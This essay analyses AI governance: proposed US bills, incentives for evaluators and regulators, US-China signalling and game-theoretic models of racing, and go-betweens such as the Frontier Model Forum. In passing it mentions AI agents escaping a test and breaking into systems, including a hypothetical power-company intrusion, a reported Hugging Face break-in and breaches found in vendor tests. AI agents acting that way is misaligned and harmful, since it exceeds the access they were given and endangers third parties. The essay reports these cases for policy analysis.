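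Critics have a recent reason to ask how much of the outline Anthropic would support in a bill. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. The November outline is stricter, perhaps because Anthropic changed its mind or responded to the criticism. Still, a lawmaker who received the draft and read the essay six weeks later would have had good reason to ask which one the company would lobby for.

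### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, shows most clearly how a statute can fill in the five items. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July 2026 version, under which the secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's definition covers risks such as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A provisional order would expire after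 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful ones would be crimes.

A rival could read those terms and predict fairly well what would happen to Lab A in an emergency. The fine alone might not deter a rich company. Ignoring a 90-day order would cost at most $900 million for a single continuing violation, about 1% of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its November share sale. Executives would probably worry more about prosecution. In 2018, Duettmann and colleagues doubted that ordinary economic incentives would be enough, given what AGI might be worth to its owner.

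Outside emergencies, the bill would require less of developers. They would write their own safety frameworks, and those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire an independent verification organisation to assess whether their safeguards were good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Honest assessors could disagree widely, since they would have to weigh benefits such as medical discoveries against a small chance of disaster. Hashim and colleagues consider the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

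The revision also dropped the July version's ban on states imposing new duties of their own on catastrophic risk. That ban was aimed at laws like those that, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. This protects the public if Congress passes a weak law, but a developer might have to explain one incident to several authorities that define it differently.

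The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require a company to persuade a regulator to approve an advanced model before releasing it. Hashim and colleagues think the act would formalise what the Trump administration already does. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI began with a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models "at the request of the US government", as Altman wrote in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress. The company could release them widely only after officials agreed in July.

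Under that informal practice, a developer has to guess what officials want, and its rivals have to guess whether officials will treat them the same way. A statute could make the criteria public. But licensing can be slow, as Sacks warned, and loose criteria would let officials favor some companies. If a company needed approval only for release, it could still use an unapproved model to speed up its own research, which is the use that most worried the employees.

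Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. Jacobs wanted a system in which Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Under the Act, government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before both internal and external use. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could sue. CAISI could require companies to state and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them.

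A limit on growth needs a measure that both sides accept, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that finding one would be difficult. Reasonable analyses of the company's scores gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9. If CAISI had set a limit of 1.5, CAISI and Anthropic could have used different analyses to reach opposite conclusions about whether Anthropic was complying. The government could avoid this dispute by limiting computing power, which is easier to count. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, so such a limit might have missed it.

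Hashim and colleagues consider delay the proposal's biggest problem. The secretary of commerce could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. If models continued to improve at about twice the earlier pace, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years used to. Until those measures took effect, developers would still have to rely on each other's promises.

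A bill that Sen. Schiff and several members of both parties introduced in July would support those promises instead of replacing them. It would cover developers that coordinate solely to reduce security risks by delaying high-risk models, provided that they first give written notice (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). The government, and perhaps other developers, would learn from the notice what the companies meant to do, but the notice would not oblige the companies to do it.

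### Incentives for those who enforce the rules

All these laws depend on regulators and testers doing their work well. In 2018 Duettmann and colleagues called for research on how to "incentivize the incentivizer", because the people who design or apply incentives respond to incentives too. An official who approves a model that later causes a disaster may lose their career, while few people will notice if a useful model arrives a year late. An official whose government is determined to lead in AI may instead face pressure to approve models quickly. To predict how strictly officials will apply a law, a developer has to understand these pressures as well as the text.

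The FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to hire a verification organisation, and a developer could prefer one that rarely found problems. Licensing these organisations would set a minimum standard. The July version would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether they were independent of the industry. Anthropic's June framework included a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to prevent what The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls "evaluator shopping". Assignment would protect evaluators' independence more than an annual report would, because they could not lose a client by being strict.

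Government evaluators would not need to please a client, but there could be too few of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined an earlier federal proposal that required CAISI to evaluate models before release but did not let it block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The requirement's strength would therefore have depended on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time. A legislature could weaken such a law without amending it by cutting the agency's budget, and a developer could gain by submitting its evidence late or in a form that took weeks to read.

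The institute suggested that the government might do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers and a private assessment industry would have to start from nothing. This seems practical at the current scale, and would suit the SAFE AI Act better than the other two bills. But the government would then both write the standards and judge whether companies meet them, so a mistake in the standards might go unnoticed. Independent verifiers could catch such mistakes if they were free to publish their disagreements with the regulator.

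The White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, through a body called the SI Force. Companies that choose their auditors before Congress decides who may serve as an auditor will have a strong interest in getting those they chose licensed later.

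## Explaining restraint between rival governments

An American law on auditors or speed limits would bind developers in the United States, but not those in China. If Congress slows American companies down, it will want some assurance that Chinese ones are slowing down too, and Beijing will want the same assurance about American ones. No court or regulator has authority over the two governments, so each has to explain its intentions to a rival that has good reason to doubt them.

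### Why rivals can miss a deal that both want

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when they could avoid the damage of war by settling beforehand. Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each. A would win a war with probability 0.5, and the war would do damage worth 0.1 to each side. Each side's expected value from fighting is then 0.4, so both prefer any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to war.

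Fearon's first explanation for why such deals fail is that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. If A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 0.8, it will refuse less than 0.7 of the territory. B still thinks A's chance is 0.5 and will offer at most 0.6. A could announce that it is stronger than it looks, but a weak A would say the same to get more territory. Showing B the weapon would convince B but also help it prepare a defense.

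The second explanation applies even if neither side has secrets. Suppose both know that A's chance of winning a war is 0.5 now and will be 0.8 next year. A can promise not to exploit its future strength, but B cannot hold it to that promise. B can expect 0.4 from fighting now, but at most 0.3 from a settlement next year. If B cares mainly about the long run, it attacks now, even though both would have preferred a lasting deal at 0.5.

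Fearon was writing about war, but his reasoning roughly applies to AI if "fighting" means racing ahead with little regard for safety. Neither government can see how capable the other's unreleased models are, and the first country to build AI that improves itself might become strong enough to ignore its earlier promises. Better explanations can help with the first problem but do little about the second, because even a government that is sincere today cannot guarantee how it will act once it has that much power.

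Ordinary politics also makes promises hard to keep. When President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, he said there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029, so this assurance would give little comfort to a Chinese official planning for the 2030s.

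### A negotiator's two audiences

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) explains how the need for domestic approval affects international negotiations. A negotiator has to agree terms with a foreign counterpart and then get them past a legislature, ministries or a ruling party at home. Putnam called the range of deals that would win this approval the "win-set". Two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap, but a negotiator with a small win-set can often get better terms by arguing that no other deal would be approved at home.

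Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many times a year foreign inspectors may visit each country's largest data centers. Congress would approve any deal with at least 20 visits, and China's leaders would accept up to 30. If the American negotiator convinces the Chinese that Congress insists on 28, the number will end up near the top of the range from 20 to 30. But if the Chinese negotiator has declared that China will never accept more than 22, and neither backs down, the talks will fail even though both countries would have accepted any number in that range.

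A foreign government can check some American claims about Congress. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips they cannot buy. If Trump told Xi that he could not relax the rules on rented chips, Xi could look up the vote and see that 94% of those voting had supported the bill, far more than the two thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. The vote does not show what the Senate would do, and the House members elected in November may hold different views.

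Chinese claims are harder to check. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, states that China cannot accept inspections that give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. If a Chinese negotiator said this, it could be a firm limit set by the security services or an opening bid, and the Americans would have no recorded vote to help them tell which. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argued in 2013 that Chinese leaders can show they are under pressure at home by allowing nationalist protests, which are risky to stop once they start. Chinese leaders have no obvious equivalent for showing that they are under pressure to keep model weights secret.

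Governments can also change each other's win-sets. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed, thought a farm deal could help Trump politically after his party's losses in the midterm elections. By buying more American crops, China could give him something to show voters, which might make a less popular AI agreement easier to defend.

### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The first dialogue took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Including AI in the trade negotiations gave it a place on a busy agenda, but it also meant that either side could stall on AI to get concessions on tariffs, or the reverse.

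Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments established a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) recorded slight differences in how they described both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by" November, while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" that would next meet "in" November. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese statement did not use it. The difference probably matters little for now, since American officials use the new term for AI in general, but it shows that one government's report of a joint agreement can be wrong or incomplete within a day.

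The incident channel could matter more. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said it would let each side alert the other to serious incidents. But public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

Suppose AI agents being tested by a Chinese developer escape and break into an American power company. China says it was an accident, but it would say the same if it had ordered the attack. A warning sent before the Americans noticed anything would be more convincing, because an attacker would lose the advantage of surprise by sending it. But Chinese officials might be tempted to wait, because warning early would mean admitting that a Chinese developer had lost control of its agents and revealing what those agents could do. They would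 have less reason to wait if both governments had agreed on what counts as a serious incident and promised not to answer a warning with sanctions.

The Shenzhen meeting produced an agreement on military AI, which Bessent described on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him stating its scope in two different ways. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that they should be involved before either country launches a "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target during a battle would break the first rule but not the second. In 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower but clearer statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

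Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges face Fearon's first problem. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read those remarks too, and they should want to disclose less the more the Americans value the talks as a source of intelligence.

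### Reading the other side as if it were one's own

Even a frank statement can mislead a listener who misjudges who is speaking and with what authority. Intelligence analysts use the term mirror-imaging for filling gaps in their knowledge by assuming the other side thinks or works as their own does. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, warned against it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

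Americans might mistake a routine Chinese protest for a major escalation. On November 17, 2026, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, called new American chip controls "typical economic coercion", as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He was answering a question at a regular briefing. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), by Paul Godwin and Alice Miller, describes a ladder of Chinese official warnings on which such an answer ranks well below a formal statement in the government's name. By that measure, his protest was fairly routine. Americans can also misread the Global Times, a newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party's People's Daily, if they give its combative opinion columns the same weight as its reports of what ministries have said.

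Chinese readers can misjudge American statements because a speaker's rank is a poor guide to what matters in Washington. A president's remark may change policy or lead to nothing, while a technical notice from the Commerce Department has legal force. Readers used to leaders setting the official position for everyone else could easily give too much weight to Trump's warm words in Shenzhen. They might also mistake Anthropic's essay calling for a lead over China for official policy, although Anthropic and the administration have often disagreed in public.

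Timing can also mislead a rival government. The Commerce Department issued the chip controls on November 16, three days before the presidents met. The timing might have been a tactic or the result of a quarrel between departments, and Beijing would have had trouble telling which. Bessent had openly described differences between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions after a scandal about the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, though AsiaOne reports that he later played them down. An official who assumes a government acts as one body would overlook such differences and see the timing as a planned message.

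### Chip controls as signals

The United States both loosened and tightened its controls on chip exports during 2026. In January, the Commerce Department began to judge applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include third-party testing in the United States and safeguards against remote use. In May, Quartz (2026) reported guidance that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate. The November rule dealt with remote access. Xinhua describes it as requiring licences for shipments to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because American officials saw a high risk that chips would reach China through those countries.

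Washington could present the November rule as enforcement of limits it had already announced. But according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted.

The export controls are a costly signal, since American companies give up sales, but they are weak evidence of restraint. The United States would want to limit China's computing power whether it meant to race or to negotiate from strength. A limit on American training runs that Chinese inspectors could check would be much better evidence, because a country that meant to race would refuse it.

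China's behavior is just as ambiguous. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were building their own supply of chips. An American planner could see this as preparation for a long race, but it could equally be caution from buyers whose supplier had changed the rules three times in a year.

### RAND's model of the choice to accelerate

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, works out when two countries would hold back. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Exactly one country builds AGI and gets A, while the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building it. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to x. If either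 accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from disasters such as loss of control, new weapons or a war between great powers.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − x, so it expects to gain (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds c, each country accelerates whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is smaller than c, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, as in an assurance game.

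Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.25 × 8 = 2, and the countries' payoffs depend on the shared cost as follows:

| | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 7 for that country, 3 for the other | 5 for that country, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

If the shared harm is 1, a country that trusts its rival completely still does better by accelerating, because its payoff is 7 rather than 6. If the harm is 3, it does better by holding back when it is at least two thirds confident that its rival will too. If the harm is 5, it needs only 40% confidence. The threshold is the gain from accelerating divided by the shared harm, so governments that take the danger more seriously can cooperate with less trust.

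But each also has to know that the other takes the danger seriously. If the United States puts the cost at 3 but thinks China puts it at 1, it will expect China to accelerate and will do the same. Abraham and colleagues therefore treat common knowledge of the risk, and verification that each side is holding back, as central.

Trump's public remarks make common knowledge harder to establish. He has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). A Chinese official who believes him should expect the United States to accelerate AI development. Xi has said that AI must develop under human control, but an American official can infer little from this because Xi gives up nothing by saying so.

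In another version of the model, the countries keep a fixed pace over many rounds until AGI arrives, earning smaller returns from ordinary progress in the meantime. Holding back can be stable even with a shared cost of 1, but only if it earns more in each round than accelerating alone would. That advantage has to exceed 0.11 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 1 if the chance is 50%. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI comes closer, which is a reason to negotiate early. If countries can change pace between rounds, the threat of retaliation also helps, but only when each side can detect cheating.

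Several of the model's assumptions resemble mirror-imaging. The model assumes that the two countries have identical payoffs and perceptions, and that companies follow their governments' choices. It also assumes that one reckless country is just as dangerous as two. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and cite evidence that the United States may care more about building frontier models and China more about deploying them widely.

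This last difference could change the result. Suppose coming second is worth 8 to China instead of 2, because it can spread an American invention through its own economy. China's gain from accelerating alone falls to 0.5, so it would hold back even at a shared loss of 1 if it were confident that the United States would too. An American who assumed that Chinese leaders had American payoffs would look for a penalty large enough to deter China, but China would need reassurance that the United States would hold back.

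### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better explanations can produce a deal in normal times. In their view, the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its own industry when it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept the inspections needed to enforce such limits. They expect rapid progress only after a disaster makes inaction too damaging, and point to the nuclear safety rules that followed Chernobyl and the banking rules that followed the 2007–08 financial crisis. They want governments to prepare draft treaties, agreed red lines and emergency contacts in advance.

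The paper appeared in March 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and later events partly support it. The governments set up an emergency channel of the kind the paper recommends, but neither accepted a limit on development. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI while Xi called for safety coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The break-in may have been too small to break the deadlock.

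A larger crisis might make restraint more popular but explanations less believable. After an attack, each government would want to avoid blame and would have little time to check the other's account. Wilkinson and colleagues recognise the danger of misattribution, and their example of COVID-19 shows that a shared disaster can lead to a disjointed response.

Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reported that on November 23, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. A UN body could offer inspectors who work for neither rival. But it could inspect only where governments let it, and Trump had rejected global rules four days before Guterres's request.

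### Trading chips for restraint

Others think the United States could persuade China to show restraint by offering it access to technology. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting them. Applying this approach to China would mean offering it chips in return for externally verifiable limits.

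The United States and China have already suspended some export controls in exchange for each other's. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in 2025, the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended export restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted companies. In return, China suspended new controls on rare earths, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The deal required little trust, because each side could see whether the other was issuing licences and shipping goods. It would be much harder to see whether a country was keeping a promise to train models more slowly.

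The approach also depends on how much China wants the chips. The small number of H200 orders suggests the leverage is weak. However, The Business Times reported in November that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. China may therefore value rented computing power more than second-tier chips.

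American officials say they restrict chips for national security, while Chinese officials say this is a pretext. If the United States offered a bargain of this kind, lifting the restrictions in return for concessions, it would seem to confirm the Chinese view. It could avoid this by tying each relaxation to a specific reduction in danger, so that China got more chips only for data centers that inspectors could monitor.

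### Restraint from strength

A third group doubts that explanations between equals will achieve much. Anthropic expects talks to be most promising when the United States is far ahead, presumably because China would then have more to gain from a deal and less hope of winning the race. Fearon's second problem is a reason to doubt this. If China expects a much stronger United States to demand more later, it has reason to hurry, steal technology or retaliate before the gap widens. An American government that wanted its lead to encourage restraint would have to explain convincingly what it would refrain from doing with that lead.

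*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that a state that bid for dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or if necessary by bombing its data centers, and that this threat should deter such bids. Deterrence does not require either side to believe the other's promises, but each has to know which projects would provoke an attack, and a government might exaggerate how little it would tolerate. An accident in a data center could also be mistaken for sabotage and prompt a real attack in reply.

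### What verification could change

Verification would help each of these approaches differently. It could let governments compare accounts quickly in a crisis, let the United States check whether China had earned its chips, or reassure a nervous rival that a large new data center was not running a secret project. It could also make sabotage easier by revealing where the most important machines are.

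During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to count each other's missile silos without admitting inspectors. Satellites can also find large data centers, but their images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep records that inspectors could later use to check how a company had trained a model, without seeing the model. If this worked, it would answer much of the Chinese objection that Wilkinson and colleagues describe. But governments would have to trust the chips, and a government that had secretly acquired other chips could train on those instead. The records would also not reveal a lead that came from better methods.

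Verification can reduce what a future government would gain by cheating, though it cannot bind that government. If a country needed six months of secret work to build a decisive lead, inspections every three months would probably reveal the project in time for its rival to respond. If AI shortened the work to six weeks, the same inspections could come too late.

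## Non-profits and forums as go-betweens

A go-between only needs both sides to be willing to talk to it, whereas inspectors need a government or a company to let them into a data center. Non-profits, universities and industry groups have all tried to act as go-betweens in AI by holding meetings, running confidential channels or drafting joint texts.

### What a go-between adds

Rivals will tell a go-between things they would not tell each other. In the example of data-center inspections, if both negotiators told a go-between their real limits in confidence, the go-between could announce that a deal was possible without revealing either number. The negotiators would still be tempted to exaggerate their limits if the go-between also chose the number of visits.

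A go-between can even get more information out of a biased speaker by passing on the speaker's messages imperfectly. *Mediation, Arbitration and Negotiation* (2009), by Maria Goltsman and colleagues, uses Crawford and Sobel's model to calculate how much this can help. In the earlier example, where a company advises the government on how strict a rule should be, from 0 to 1, a bias of 0.25 made the company's direct advice uninformative.

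Now suppose the company says "low" or "high" to a go-between in private. The go-between always passes on "low" but changes one "high" in ten to "low". The government knows this but cannot tell which messages were changed. The company then says "low" if the need is below one sixth, and "high" otherwise. The government sets the rule at 0.25 when it hears "low" and about 0.58 when it hears "high", and its average squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.063.

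This works because the government has to allow for changed messages, so "low" no longer leads to a very light rule. A company that knows the need is close to 0 therefore gets almost exactly the rule it wants by telling the truth. If its original message leaked, the government would ignore the go-between's version and the company would go back to exaggerating. Real go-betweens don't change messages at random, but a summary that attributes a view to "some developers" blurs it in a similar way.

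The Paris Peace Forum (2026) acted as a kind of go-between when it studied who pays for research into how people could misuse new AI systems. With a French partner, it consulted researchers and funders in ten countries and quoted them anonymously. A researcher could therefore say that funding was inadequate without offending a funder. However, readers can't judge what an anonymous speaker had to gain.

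Organisers who hear from each group separately can also notice differences that a joint statement would hide. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions before a UN dialogue in 2026. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others ranked safety first.

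A go-between can also ask all sides to comment on a single draft. American mediators did this at Camp David in 1978, taking successive versions of one text to the Egyptians and the Israelis, so that each side criticised the draft instead of defending its own proposal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, is a text of this kind. Its contributors came from developers, government institutes, universities and civil society, and some were from China. It covers topics such as assessing the risk of losing control of AI and securing testing facilities. Agreement was easier because the text lists research priorities and didn't require anyone to accept a limit on their own work.

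### Money, law and access

A go-between's donors can make one side distrust it. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is among the largest funders of AI safety work. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested early in Anthropic. Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025. An official who agreed with him might see any group that Coefficient Giving funds as Anthropic's ally, even if the group had never dealt with the company.

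US tax law restricts what many non-profits can do with such money. A charity registered under section 501(c)(3) can lose its tax exemption if it lobbies too much. If it chooses to have its lobbying measured by spending, it may spend 20% of its first $500,000 a year on lobbying and smaller shares of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. The limit is therefore $250,000 for a charity that spends $2 million a year, and $1 million, or 2%, for one that spends $50 million.

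These limits cover attempts to influence legislation. A charity may still publish balanced analysis, answer a committee's written request for technical advice, or press an agency to change its regulations. It could explain to Congress why developers fear antitrust lawsuits, but if it urged members to vote for a particular exemption, the cost would usually count as lobbying.

Trade associations registered under section 501(c)(6) have no cap on lobbying. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, is one of them but has its own policy against lobbying. In June 2026 its director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policies. In *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), he nevertheless asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. A legislator could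 take that request as a neutral account of a constraint or as lobbying by the six companies that support the forum.

Companies also control what a go-between can see. Anthropic, for example, dropped one of METR's checks midway through its 2026 assessment. A go-between that several companies rely on has some protection because it can compare what they tell it, but any of them can stop talking to it.

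Confidentiality has legal limits too. Many meetings use the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule has no legal force, and a court can order people to hand over their notes.

OpenAI used this power in 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, when it subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project and Encode. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's request to stop OpenAI's restructuring. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI said it was trying to find out whether Musk was funding its critics. Whatever OpenAI's motive, a former employee who had spoken to Encode in confidence would have had reason to worry. Developers have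 similar reasons for caution, since the plaintiffs in *Buist* could ask for records of any forum where the companies discussed slowing down.

### The Foresight meetings and the Partnership on AI

The Foresight Institute held yearly strategy meetings on AGI from 2017 to 2019. The first covered timelines and policy, and 72% of respondents to a follow-up survey wanted the next to focus on coordination, especially between great powers. Staff from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain attended in 2018 and 2019, along with academics and people from safety organisations. The 2019 participant list includes no government body or Chinese developer.

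Duettmann and colleagues report that the 2019 meeting, held in San Francisco under the Chatham House Rule, included a session on communicating about AI safety that compared two projects by goal, audience, message and medium. The Partnership on AI wanted to replace the public's image of AI as a murderous machine with realistic, hopeful stories in films, novels and journalism. Foresight planned a 100-page primer to persuade talented students that they could help build a good future. Both projects were meant to make cooperation more attractive, but neither was aimed at the officials and executives who would have to negotiate it.

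Another session reviewed more than two dozen project ideas from an earlier conference in Puerto Rico. At least a dozen still had no clear leader or host institution. The Future of Life Institute had a list of over 1,000 prospective volunteers, and participants concluded that too few people were able to lead a project.

At least one proposal found a leader. Brian Tse told the meeting that Chinese and foreign organisations had no mechanism for reducing AI risks together, and proposed an initiative to create partnerships. He later founded Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and international cooperation. The participants also wanted researchers to describe the unintended consequences of their work when submitting papers. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began to require statements on broader impacts in 2020, but other researchers had already proposed this, so the meeting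 deserves little credit.

The Partnership on AI is larger and more permanent. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016 to work with universities and civil society groups. It has issued voluntary guidance on publishing risky research, on synthetic media and, in 2023, on releasing the most capable models safely.

The Partnership has also had trouble keeping the members that made it a useful go-between. Baidu was its first Chinese member, which Duettmann and colleagues treated as a sign of progress in 2019, but the company left the next year, reportedly because of the cost. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020, saying it had found no evidence that the Partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes. After such a group leaves, companies can still cite the forum as evidence that they consult their critics, even though fewer critics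 belong to it.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a channel between companies. In March 2025, all its members signed an agreement to share information, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and that this has helped them improve safety. The forum planned to offer the arrangement to other frontier developers.

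Sharing a jailbreak gives a rival something useful, so it is better evidence of cooperation than a joint statement. But the sharer loses little, and the agreement is narrow, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) notes. Lab B could not learn from anything in the three categories when Lab A would slow down or on what conditions.

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that trained on outputs from the three companies' models, according to a Bloomberg report cited in the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*. The three had both commercial and safety reasons to stop the copying. Sharing these methods probably strengthened trust among the forum's members, but it makes the forum a poor go-between for American and Chinese developers.

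The forum also does not guarantee that its members will explain a common problem together. In late July 2026, Irregular, a company that tests AI models, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all forum members, that their models had breached systems during its tests. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular considered the breaches a single issue, but the companies disclosed them separately, with Google last. A joint announcement could have shown a weakness affecting all four companies, which a reader of the first announcement would have seen as one company's accident.

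The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes voluntary sharing between companies from reporting incidents to authorities, and argues that a mechanism designed for both may do neither well. The Irregular case supports the distinction. A private warning can help developers fix a fault quickly, but officials and the public need a separate way to learn of it.

A forum that speaks for several companies may also obscure their differences. In June, Amodei argued that Claude Mythos Preview had made the case for stronger regulation undeniable. The same month, Meserole told Congress that recent models did not represent an unexpected jump in capability. He cited a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models scored about 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos later reached 93%. Both could be right, since a foreseeable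 danger may still require action. But a legislator who heard only Meserole's account might not have learned how urgent one of his forum's member companies considered the matter.

### Scientists who write one text

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started the dialogues in 2023, and five have taken place. Participants in Beijing in 2024 proposed red lines for AI development. Those who met in Venice that September discussed how to enforce the red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The 2025 meeting in Shanghai dealt with AI that pursues unintended aims, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

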